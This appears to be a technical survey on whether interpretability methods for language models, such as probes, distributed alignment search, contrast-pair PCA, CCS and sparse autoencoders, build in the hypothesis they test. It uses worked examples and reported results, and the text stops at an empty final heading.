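# Whether unsupervised and weakly supervised methods for finding representations in language models can avoid building in the hypothesis they test

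## What does it mean for a method to build in the hypothesis it tests?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. A language model turns a text into many intermediate numbers before it outputs the next word, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They have claimed that the numbers in various models encode whether a statement is true, whether the subject of a sentence is singular, or where the pieces are on a game board. Such a claim usually rests on a method that searches the network for the proposed quantity. Most of these methods start from a description of the quantity, which may be labelled examples, pairs of inputs that differ in it, or a small program that the network supposedly carries out. A positive result may therefore reflect the network, the description, or both.

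### Activations, directions and subspaces

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation, or state, at that site. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the network's main channel, the residual stream, as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

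A state *h* of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a vector *v* of length one, and the product *v*·*h* measures how far *h* extends along it. Several directions together span a subspace. Researchers look for directions because single numbers in the state are often poor units of meaning. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and the individual axes of the residual stream have no special status. Many methods also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, so a method that relies on it already assumes something about what it may find.

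### Information that is present and information that the network uses

The simplest way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from labelled activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. Suppose an engineer adds a number to one layer that records whether the prompt contains a comma, but doesn't connect it to any later layer. A probe will detect the comma perfectly, even though the added number has no effect on the output.

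To test for use, one has to change the state and watch the output. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher takes the direction *w* that a probe has learned and subtracts the state's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If performance on the task falls, the network was relying on something in that component. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's performance on a property does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from this result. However, Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged task performance does not prove that the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

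*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an example of this gap from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but copying the state at a single position into another run transferred the task 0% of the time. The task transferred only when the researchers copied the states at nearly all the positions together. So the network did use the information, but not at the single position where a probe could easily read it.

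Researchers gathered both kinds of evidence for Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They used probes to recover the board from the model's activations, and they changed the activations to test whether the predicted moves would change to suit the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating probes mainly as evidence that information is present and interventions as evidence that behaviour depends on it.

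### A small algorithm as a hypothesis

A hypothesis about use must be more exact than "the network knows X". Researchers often write it as a high-level causal model, which consists of a few variables and the functions that connect them. They can run the model like a program, or intervene on it by setting a variable by hand and recomputing everything that depends on it.

The running example is hierarchical equality, a task from psychology that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used to study neural networks. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Thus (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

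- *L*: are *w* and *x* equal?
- *R*: are *y* and *z* equal?
- Output: do *L* and *R* agree?

Other algorithms also solve the task. One computes only *L* and leaves the rest to the final step. Another stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. Geiger and colleagues tested both as alternatives. All of these algorithms give the right answer on every input, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them. They differ in what should happen when someone changes an internal value.

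### One interchange intervention, by hand

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input while replacing part of its state with the value from a source input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote out a small network for hierarchical equality by hand. A simplified version, for objects coded as 0 or 1, has four hidden numbers:

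*h*₁ = max(0, *w* − *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − *w*), *h*₃ = max(0, *y* − *z*), *h*₄ = max(0, *z* − *y*)

The output is |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)|, and zero counts as "true". The hypothesis is that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together carry *L*.

With (0, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 0) as the source, the answer is true for both inputs, because both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source. In the high-level model, *L* now takes its source value, "unequal", while *R* keeps its base value, "equal". These differ, so the model predicts false. In the network, the hidden numbers are (0, 0, 0, 0) for the base and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the source. Copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and the output is |1 − 0| = 1, which is false, as predicted. Neither input produces false by itself, so it is hard to explain the agreement as the patch merely carrying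 over the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. The table shows the same exercise for four pairs and adds a worse hypothesis, that *h*₁ alone carries *L*.

| Base | Source | Predicted | After copying *h*₁ and *h*₂ | After copying *h*₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | false | false | true |
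| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | false | false | false |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | false | false | true |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | true | true | true |
| **IIA** | | | **4/4 = 100%** | **2/4 = 50%** |

Over all 256 possible pairs of inputs, copying both numbers scores 100% and copying *h*₁ alone scores about 66%. An intervention with no effect would score 50%, because base and source already agree on *L* in half of the pairs. An IIA score therefore means little without this baseline.

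A variable in a trained network rarely has neurons to itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "*p* and *q*". It first rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a blend of both, and it outputs true when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. With *p* = 0, *q* = 1 as the base input and *p* = *q* = 1 as the source, replacing the base's *p* with the source's should make the answer true. Copying the first neuron from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. If one instead rotates both states back by 20 degrees, copies the coordinate that holds *p*, and rotates the result forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is true.

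The rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the state so that separate coordinates stand for separate hypothesised variables. In general, if the columns of *P* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace, the intervention replaces the base state *h_b* with *h_b* + *PP*ᵀ(*h_s* − *h_b*), where *h_s* is the source state. The angle is known in this example but not in a real network, so distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the rotation to make the interventions produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts.

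### Leakage

That last step can introduce leakage, a positive result that comes from what researchers gave the method. To check for leakage, researchers can ask whether the method would still have produced a positive result if the network had lacked the variable.

For example, suppose the first hidden layer of a network for hierarchical equality only copies the four objects and leaves every comparison to later layers, so it does not contain *L*. Suppose also that a researcher can use any invertible alignment map, and the map turns (*w*, *x*) into (*w*, "equal" or "unequal"). This map is invertible for objects coded as 0 or 1, since *w* and the label together determine *x*. With the same base and source as before, the base pair (0, 0) becomes (0, equal) and the source pair (0, 1) becomes (0, unequal). Swapping the label and translating back gives *w* = 0, *x* = 1, so the later layers receive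 (0, 1, 1, 1) and output false, as the high-level model predicts. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so IIA at this layer is 100%, even though the layer only copies the objects and the map compares *w* with *x*.

Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about probes. A researcher who wants to know whether the network has encoded a property may learn only that a sufficiently complex probe can compute it from the state.

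When leakage occurs, the network may still have the variable, but the result may be worthless as evidence because the method would have produced it whether or not the network had it. Leakage also comes in degrees. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how much of a large change in output under a trained intervention is due to the network and how much is due to the training. They compare the trained intervention with whole-state patching, an interchange intervention that copies the entire state at a site and involves no training, so it has no learned component that a hypothesis could shape.

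Researchers cannot run this counterfactual directly, because they cannot remove one variable from a trained network and leave everything else unchanged. They use stand-ins instead, such as a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known stand-in from neuroscience, a dead salmon in whose brain scans a standard analysis found "active" regions.

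### Three places where a hypothesis can enter

A researcher can use a hypothesis to choose what to measure, to guide how a method is fitted, or to judge the fit. These uses carry very different risks, but people often treat them as one when they say that a method "assumes what it sets out to prove".

Using a hypothesis to decide what to measure is harmless and almost unavoidable. In the table, the choice to copy both *h*₁ and *h*₂ came from one hypothesis about *L*, and the choice to copy only *h*₁ came from another. The network's weights still determined the outputs, so either hypothesis could have failed, and the second one did.

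Fitting is different because the hypothesis shapes the probe or alignment map used to test it. An optimiser adjusts the probe or map to match the hypothesis, and each added degree of freedom makes a match less surprising. Fitting can still test the hypothesis if the map is tightly limited, because such a map can fail to fit, and that failure would be informative.

The danger is greatest when the score uses the same information as the fit. In their hierarchical equality experiment, Geiger and colleagues report IIA for the learned alignments on the training data. Testing on new pairs of inputs would guard against a rotation that fits only the training pairs. But the high-level model would also supply the correct answers for the new pairs, and the map in the copying network above would easily pass on them too.

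### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this debate more than a decade earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse the selection. They argue that a hypothesis may determine which bars appear in a chart, but that only the data should determine the bars' heights.

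Their demonstration used brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects under two different tasks. The researchers first used all the data to select the small volumes of brain tissue (voxels) that distinguished any two conditions, and then split the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier could apparently identify both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but the results were equivalent when random numbers replaced the scans. When the researchers selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75% and remained significant. The flawed analysis could not distinguish the real finding from the spurious one.

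Of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all of these papers' main claims were wrong. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that a related form of circular reasoning, presenting existing knowledge as new discovery, affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. Using data twice distorts a test when the selection and the test statistic are not independent under the null hypothesis, but it is not always an error, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues.

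Fresh data exposes double dipping because double dipping fits noise, and the noise in fresh data is different. This remedy does not carry over to a map that computes *L* from the four objects. Such a map has found a real regularity in the inputs, which will also be present in the next data set, and the error lies in attributing that regularity to the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Splitting the data addresses only estimation error.

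### Discovering a variable and testing for one

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also describe the problem as using the same data to explore and to confirm. Interpretability research involves both steps, and Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and causal interventions to test them.

A method for discovery must be able to find variables that nobody proposed. It can produce many false leads, provided someone checks them afterwards. DAS is poorly suited to discovery because it can only look for the variables in the high-level model it is given. A method for testing can look for a variable specified in advance, but it must be able to fail when that variable is absent. Preferably, its results should also favour one algorithm over its rivals.

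Searching without labels helps mainly with discovery, because it keeps the researcher's list of concepts out of the search. But a pattern found in unlabelled activations has no name, so someone has to inspect the inputs that produce it and decide that it means, for example, "equal". If the evidence for that name consists of the same inputs that suggested it, the reasoning is still circular, because the researcher has built in the hypothesis after the search instead of before it.

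## What counts as supervision?

In machine learning, supervised training uses examples labelled with the correct answers, and unsupervised training uses examples without them. Interpretability researchers apply the same distinction to methods that search a network for variables. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls a search supervised if the researcher puts task-specific information into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This information may be labelled data or a hypothesised causal graph. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind interchange interventions, makes the same distinction. It classes probes and DAS as supervised, and principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as unsupervised. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. An SAE is a network trained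 to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary.

One reason to search without labels is that the researcher may have chosen the wrong ones. Early work on Othello-GPT looked for representations of black and white pieces. Later work found that the model instead represents "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the same piece switches between the two with every turn. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* uses this case to argue for methods that need no hypothesis in advance.

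However, this definition of supervision covers only the loss. Researchers also choose the inputs, the kind of map, where to look and which result to report, and they can build in a hypothesis through any of these choices.

### Counterfactual outputs

DAS trains on the outputs that the high-level causal model predicts, so its targets depend on the hypothesis even though it needs no labels for activations. With the earlier base (0, 0, 1, 1) and source (0, 1, 1, 0), swapping *L* makes the predicted answer false. If the high-level model instead stores only the identity of the first object, the swap replaces 0 with 0 and the predicted answer stays true. DAS would therefore train towards opposite answers on the same pair of inputs under these two hypotheses.

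The hypothesis contributes less when the target is the correct answer for the source input, as in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. For example, *CausalGym* patches "The author near the senators" with a state from "The authors near the senators" and trains DAS to make the model continue with "are". The researcher still chooses to transfer grammatical number, but doesn't need an intermediate variable to work out the target.

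### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs built to differ in the property under study. Such pairs can replace labels almost entirely.

Suppose a network reads eight short reviews, one for each combination of topic (film or restaurant), tense (past or present) and sentiment (positive or negative). Its state for each review consists of three numbers: 3 or −3 for topic, 2 or −2 for tense, and 1 or −1 for sentiment. "The film was wonderful" might have the state (3, 2, 1). The variances of the three numbers are 9, 4 and 1, so PCA on the eight states puts topic first and sentiment last.

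Now the researcher pairs each review with the one that differs only in sentiment, puts each pair in random order, and subtracts the second state from the first. Topic and tense cancel, leaving a difference of (0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, −2). As long as both orders occur, the differences vary only along sentiment, so PCA returns the sentiment direction. If the researcher instead pairs the same reviews so that they differ only in tense, PCA returns the tense direction.

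| Input to PCA | Variance along topic | Along tense | Along sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight states | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Differences within sentiment pairs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Differences within tense pairs | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The states and the algorithm are the same in every row, and PCA never receives a label, so the pairing alone determines which property it finds. With labels, the researcher could subtract the mean negative state from the mean positive state, which gives (0, 0, 2), the same direction. The labels would add only which end is positive.

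The pairing cannot put sentiment into the network's states. If the network had the same state for both members of every pair, all the differences would be zero. But "wonderful" and "terrible" are different words, and the states at those words will differ in almost any network. PCA will therefore return some direction, so its existence is weak evidence that the network represents sentiment. The evidence is stronger if one direction accounts for most of the differences, if it also separates reviews outside the pairs, or if changing the state along it changes the output.

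Arora and colleagues ran PCA on the pooled states of their pairs instead of on the differences, so the other words in the sentences still contributed to the variation. They scored each direction by how far patching along it moved the log odds towards the source's answer. In Pythia-31m, a very small language model, PCA scored 0.32 on the "author near the senators" task, while the difference of means, which uses labels, scored 2.37. On a task that contrasts sentences beginning "While the" with sentences beginning "The", PCA scored 2.76 and the difference of means 2.84. PCA probably came so close on the second task because the contrast dominates the variation there, which it doesn't in the first task. Similarly, sentiment dominated the variation in the example only after pairing.

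### The dataset

Even with fixed pairs, the mix of examples matters. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth in pairs such as "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No". It trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to the two members, without labels for which one is true. Before training, it subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe doesn't simply detect whether the final word is "Yes" or "No".

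*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that this step can also remove information about truth. If "Yes" is always correct, the average difference between the two groups includes the difference between true and false, so the subtraction removes that too. The review example has the same problem if the positive review always comes first. Every difference is then (0, 0, 2), and nothing remains once PCA subtracts the mean.

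The original CCS experiments all used balanced sets, with "Yes" correct about as often as "No". When two of these sets were unbalanced in the later work, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a textual entailment task. CCS therefore tolerates moderate imbalance, at least on these two sets. But guaranteeing balance requires knowing the true answers, the labels CCS was meant to do without.

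The choice of text can also narrow what an SAE finds. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods can separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city's continent and its language. For each type of entity, they trained an SAE on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned an entity from the training set. The training never used the label "continent", but the researchers had already limited the text to the entities they meant to study.

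### The map, the site and the dimension

Arora and colleagues look for a single direction because their features are binary and they rely on the linear representation hypothesis. A single direction would be too narrow for the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. A wider class of maps can capture more but also makes leakage easier, as in the network that only copied its inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) trains DAS with an invertible linear map that can stretch the state, whereas the usual version only rotates or reflects it.

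Unsupervised methods restrict their maps too. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) proposes neighbor distance minimization, which trains a rotation on activations alone. The method divides the rotated state into perpendicular subspaces so that, within each one, every state lies close to some other state. Each subspace is meant to hold values that exclude one another, just as the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob.

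Whether this method builds in the hypothesis depends on the claim being tested. The method always returns perpendicular subspaces, so finding them is no evidence that the network organises its states that way. But an inductive bias about the form of a representation can leave its content open. The objective contains nothing about the previous word in the text, for example, so if one subspace turns out to carry that word, the objective did not build in that result.

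Researchers also choose where to look and how large a part of the state to replace. Huang and colleagues tried each method at all 32 layers of Llama2-7B and reported its highest score on the test data. They also varied the replaced part from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Replacing larger parts generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed the other attributes more.

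Arora and colleagues also use the evaluation data to pick the best region of the sentence at each layer, which is a mild form of double dipping. This had little influence on the overall comparison, because random directions went through the same selection and averaged only 0.01 to 0.05. PCA averaged 0.48 to 2.15, depending on the model.

### Settings tuned on the final score

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. If the researcher chooses them by the final score, that score influences the method even if the loss does not include it. Arora and colleagues tuned theirs on separate development data. In Pythia-14m, a higher learning rate raised the DAS score from 1.63 to 3.91. In Pythia-70m, a suitable penalty on large weights raised the probe score from 1.72 to 2.70.

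The probe result is more surprising, because a probe's loss involves only activations and class labels. But the researchers chose the probe's penalty by how strongly the resulting direction changed the model's output. For models larger than Pythia-70m, they trained two probes with different penalties and reported the better one. Choosing between two probes allows far less fitting than DAS, which was trained for 100 steps directly on the desired output.

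The same thing happens when researchers choose among finished alignment maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* keeps the DAS map with the best IIA, although it then tests that map on data not used for training.

### Selecting and naming features

An unsupervised method may return thousands of features, and someone has to decide which of them represent the hypothesised variable. Huang and colleagues list the supervision for PCA and SAEs as "None", but they used attribute labels to select features after the features had been learned. To find the features for "continent", they trained a classifier to predict continents from all the features and kept those with large enough weights.

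This selection may be why the SAE came close to a supervised method. The score in *RAVEL* is the average of how often patching changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged, both as percentages. On entities absent from training, the SAE scored 48.6 and a probe trained on attribute labels scored 48.8. On new prompts, the SAE scored 46.8 and the probe 50.9. Selecting features with labels is not enough if the features don't separate the attributes, since PCA's features were selected the same way and scored 39.5 on new entities, slightly below the 40.5 for replacing the whole state.

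Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision leads to better performance, and DAS scored 56.5 on new entities. But the score measures the outputs of interchange interventions, and DAS is trained on outputs of the same kind. Its lead therefore reflects both better features and training that resembles the test.

### A division by objective

The usual division puts a linear probe and DAS in the same group, because a researcher supplies the correct answers for both. Their losses nevertheless measure different things:

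- Probe: −Σ log *q*(class | state)
- DAS: −Σ log *p*(target output | base input, patched state)

The probe's loss is computed from the state and the label without running the later layers, whereas the DAS loss depends on the output those layers compute from the patched state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose grouping methods by what their objective requires of the intervention's effect on the output:

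- An *effect-seeking* objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. DAS has this kind of objective when it uses cross-entropy, the loss above.
- A *target-aimed* objective is lowest at a set effect, for example the change in output that results from replacing the whole input.
- A *representation-only* objective ignores the effect of the intervention. Probes, differences of means and PCA belong here.

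Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and replacing the whole input with a source input raises the log odds of the source's answer from −2 to 2, an effect of 4. Patching along direction A also has an effect of 4, while patching along direction B has an effect of 6 and brings the log odds to 4. Cross-entropy is 0.13 for A and 0.02 for B, so a search that minimizes it would select B, which has the larger effect. Squared error from the target effect of 4 is 0 for A and 4 for B, so a search that minimizes this error would select A. A probe's loss does not measure this difference in effect. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would count both patches as successes because the source's answer is more likely in both cases.

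The scores in *CausalGym* support separating DAS from the other supervised methods. In Pythia-6.9b, DAS averaged 9.95, the probe 3.42, the difference of means 2.91, and linear discriminant analysis, which also uses class labels, 0.27. Unsupervised PCA scored 1.81. The supervised methods span almost the whole range of scores, and Arora and colleagues note that DAS is the only one with a causal training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that changing only the objective removes most of DAS's excess over whole-state patching.

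This grouping has its own limitation. It classes both a probe trained on thousands of labels and an SAE trained on none as representation-only, so it doesn't show how much the researcher specified in advance. It also doesn't account for choices made after training, such as selecting a probe by its causal effect. A description of a method needs to include both its objective and the information that went into it.

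### Seven methods compared

The table applies both divisions to seven methods in their usual form. The last three rows extend Tanyel and Ayvaz's definition to methods that also train without running an intervention.

| Method | Training targets | Pairs | Dataset | Class of maps | Site and dimension | Settings to tune | Selection and naming | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Class labels | Not needed | Examples of each class | One direction for two classes | Layer, position | Weight penalty | Named in advance | Representation-only |
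| Difference of means | Class labels | Not needed | Examples of each class | One direction | Layer, position | Almost none | Named in advance | Representation-only |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs | Base and source inputs | Inputs that the high-level model covers | Rotation | Layer, position, subspace size | Learning rate | Named in advance | Effect-seeking with cross-entropy |
| PCA on contrast-pair differences | None | Define the property | Both orders within pairs | Perpendicular directions | Layer, position | Number of components | Pairing suggests the name; sign open | Representation-only |
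| CCS | None | Define the property | "Yes" and "No" both often correct | One direction and a threshold | Layer, position | Training settings | Pairing suggests the name; sign open | Representation-only |
| SAE | None | Not needed | Broad or selected text | Sparse dictionary | Layer, dictionary size | Strength of the sparsity penalty | After training | Representation-only |
| Neighbor distance minimization | None | Not needed | Sample of activations | Rotation into perpendicular subspaces | Layer, initial subspace size | Distance measure, threshold for merging subspaces | After training | Representation-only |

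In methods further down the table, researchers tend to introduce the hypothesis through their choice of pairs or features rather than through the training targets. PCA on pair differences and CCS require the researcher to choose the property before collecting any activations, while the last two methods let the researcher wait until after training to name a variable.

### What "weakly supervised" means

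"Weak supervision" has no settled meaning that specifies how much of a hypothesis is built into a method. In general machine learning, the term often describes the quality of the training signal. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses it for noisy, indirect or incomplete signals, such as rules of thumb or the outputs of another model. By this definition, a set of truth labels with many mistakes is weak supervision, even though the labels specify exactly which variable to look for.

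Others use the term for pairings used in place of labels. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions by making matching pairs similar and mismatched pairs dissimilar. The captions provide information about what the images contain, even though nobody assigns the images to categories.

By this standard, contrast pairs would also be weak supervision. They are arguably stronger supervision than captions, because a researcher builds them to isolate one property, while captions come with the images and describe many things at once. Yet Schouten and Bloem (2025), who recast CCS as a problem with an exact solution, call it an "unsupervised probing method", following the convention that only labels count as supervision.

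*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, calls ReFT-r1, another method that uses pairs, "supervised". ReFT-r1 trains a direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it, using responses to an instruction that include the concept and responses that do not. The researcher records which response contains the concept, whereas in CCS the researcher does not record which member of a pair is true. The difference between "supervised" and "unsupervised" can thus be one bit per pair, and in the review example those bits changed only the sign of the direction.

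## What does distributed alignment search take from the hypothesis?

A researcher using contrast pairs may leave as little as one bit per pair unspecified, but distributed alignment search (DAS) leaves none, because the high-level causal model determines every target. However, DAS keeps the network's weights fixed, and its alignment map can only rotate or reflect the state. Whether DAS can produce a spurious result therefore depends on how closely an optimiser can match the targets by adjusting that map alone.

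### The algorithm and its loss

DAS has six steps:

1. The researcher writes down a high-level causal model and picks one of its variables, such as *L* in hierarchical equality.
2. The researcher picks a site (a layer and a token position) and a number of dimensions *k* that the variable may occupy there.
3. For many pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*, the high-level model computes a target *t*(*b*, *s*). This is the answer for *b* when *L* has the value it takes in *s*.
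4. The network runs on both inputs. The current rotation re-describes the two states at the site, *k* rotated coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse rotation translates the result back.
5. The later layers compute an output from the patched state. An optimiser then adjusts the rotation, and nothing else, to make the target more probable.
6. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

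The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy

−Σ log *p*( *t*(*b*, *s*) | *b*, *h_b* + *PP*ᵀ(*h_s* − *h_b*) )

where the sum runs over the training pairs and the *k* columns of *P* are the directions assigned to the variable.

The high-level model determines *t*. The researcher's guess about the variable's location determines which states *h_b* and *h_s* are, and a guess about its size determines how many columns *P* has. The hypothesis also shapes the pairs. For the high-level model with both *L* and *R*, Geiger and colleagues sometimes swapped one variable and sometimes both, each from its own source input. *P* starts out random, so anything it encodes about *L* comes from *t*, which is then also used to compute IIA.

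Distributed alignment search (DAS) does not help the researcher choose which algorithm to look for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls DAS a "what-then-where" method because the researcher first fixes an algorithm and then searches for it in the model. The paper adds that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try.

The two-neuron network for "*p* and *q*" shows how training adjusts the rotation. Suppose the log odds of "true" are the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8. For the earlier base and source, the target is "true". The loss is 0.83 without a rotation (a sum of 1.54) and 0.65 at 20 degrees (a sum of 1.88), so gradient descent moves the rotation in the right direction. On this pair alone it would overshoot, because the loss keeps falling until about 32 degrees. Training on other pairs counteracts this. If base and source differ only in *q*, swapping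 *p* should change nothing, but at 32 degrees it shifts the sum by about 0.3.

For step 6, Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples per task and score on 100 others. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) also corrects for predictions that are correct without any intervention, by reporting (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline). In the hand-written network for hierarchical equality, copying *h*₁ alone scored 66% against a baseline of 50%. The correction reduces this to about 32%, while copying both *h*₁ and *h*₂ still scores 100%.

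### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it solved hierarchical equality perfectly and then ran DAS with each of the three high-level models. The table gives the best IIA from three training runs, for layers of 16 neurons and an intervention size of 8.

| Hypothesised variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* and *R* | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
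| *L* only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The failures in this table are as informative as the success, because the optimiser had the same network and the same freedom in every cell. It could not make the first object's identity fit at any layer. It also could not make *L* and *R* fit at layer 3, perhaps because the network has already combined them by then. At layer 1, a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 for *L* and *R*, so without a rotation the researchers might have rejected a hypothesis that DAS supports with a perfect score.

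### Boundless DAS and HyperDAS

In principle, a researcher who uses DAS has to repeat the training for every site and every *k*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the search over *k* with a variant called Boundless DAS. It gives each rotated coordinate *i* a weight between 0 and 1:

*m_i* = σ((*i* − *l*)/β) · σ((*u* − *i*)/β)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, *l* and *u* are boundaries that the optimiser can move, and β shrinks during training. The boundaries are therefore gradual enough at first for gradient descent to move them, and nearly sharp by the end. For example, if *l* = 0 and *u* = 2.5, coordinates 2 and 3 have weights of 0.55 and 0.36 when β = 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 when β = 0.1.

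Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. They compared four high-level models. The last column below shows the results after the baseline correction, with their random rotations as the baseline.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Random rotation | Corrected |
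|---|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Both prices, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first two hypotheses scored clearly higher than the last two, and the correction widens the gap. The alignments also carried over to new prompts. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. When the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the highest IIA was 0.83, whereas a rotation that had only learned to promote the word "yes" should have failed.

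*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token position by training a second network. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the language model's states for two prompts. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it selects the last token of "Vienna" and the word "Paris" and constructs a subspace to swap. After the swap, the model continues the first prompt with "France". The researchers still choose the layer and the subspace's dimension (128 out of 4,096). In both Boundless DAS and HyperDAS, they still supply the variable and the target outputs.

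The description in HyperDAS creates a new risk of leakage. Sun and colleagues train on RAVEL, where the target is the source's attribute if the prompt asks about the attribute under study, and the base's attribute if it asks about another. A second network that receives both the description and the prompt could check whether they match and then patch everything or nothing, without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues warn that access to both allows a trivial solution, and they mask the base prompt to prevent it.

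### Networks that have learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered the hierarchical equality task at the chance rate of 50%. The input was 16 numbers, four for each object. Training the rotation did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports that IIA rose to 0.64 with a hidden layer 256 times the size of the input.

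Geiger and colleagues explain that a larger layer contains more random structure for DAS to search through, and they conclude from the result that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from that structure. A score of 0.64 is far from 1.00, but it is higher than the 0.60 that the search over whole neurons reached in the trained network, so a modest IIA in a wide network is poor evidence for a hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which also tries non-linear maps, likewise finds that alignment improves with hidden size.

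Wu and colleagues repeated the check on a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, the architecture behind Alpaca. When they trained the rotation on the network's first layer, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. At the tokens near 66%, the rotation made "yes" or "no" likely but did not tell the two cases apart. That is still a real effect, since the random network almost never gave either answer without the intervention. The alignment's IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness checks, such as new price ranges and altered instructions, and on a second random network with a different seed.

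### Arbitrary labels

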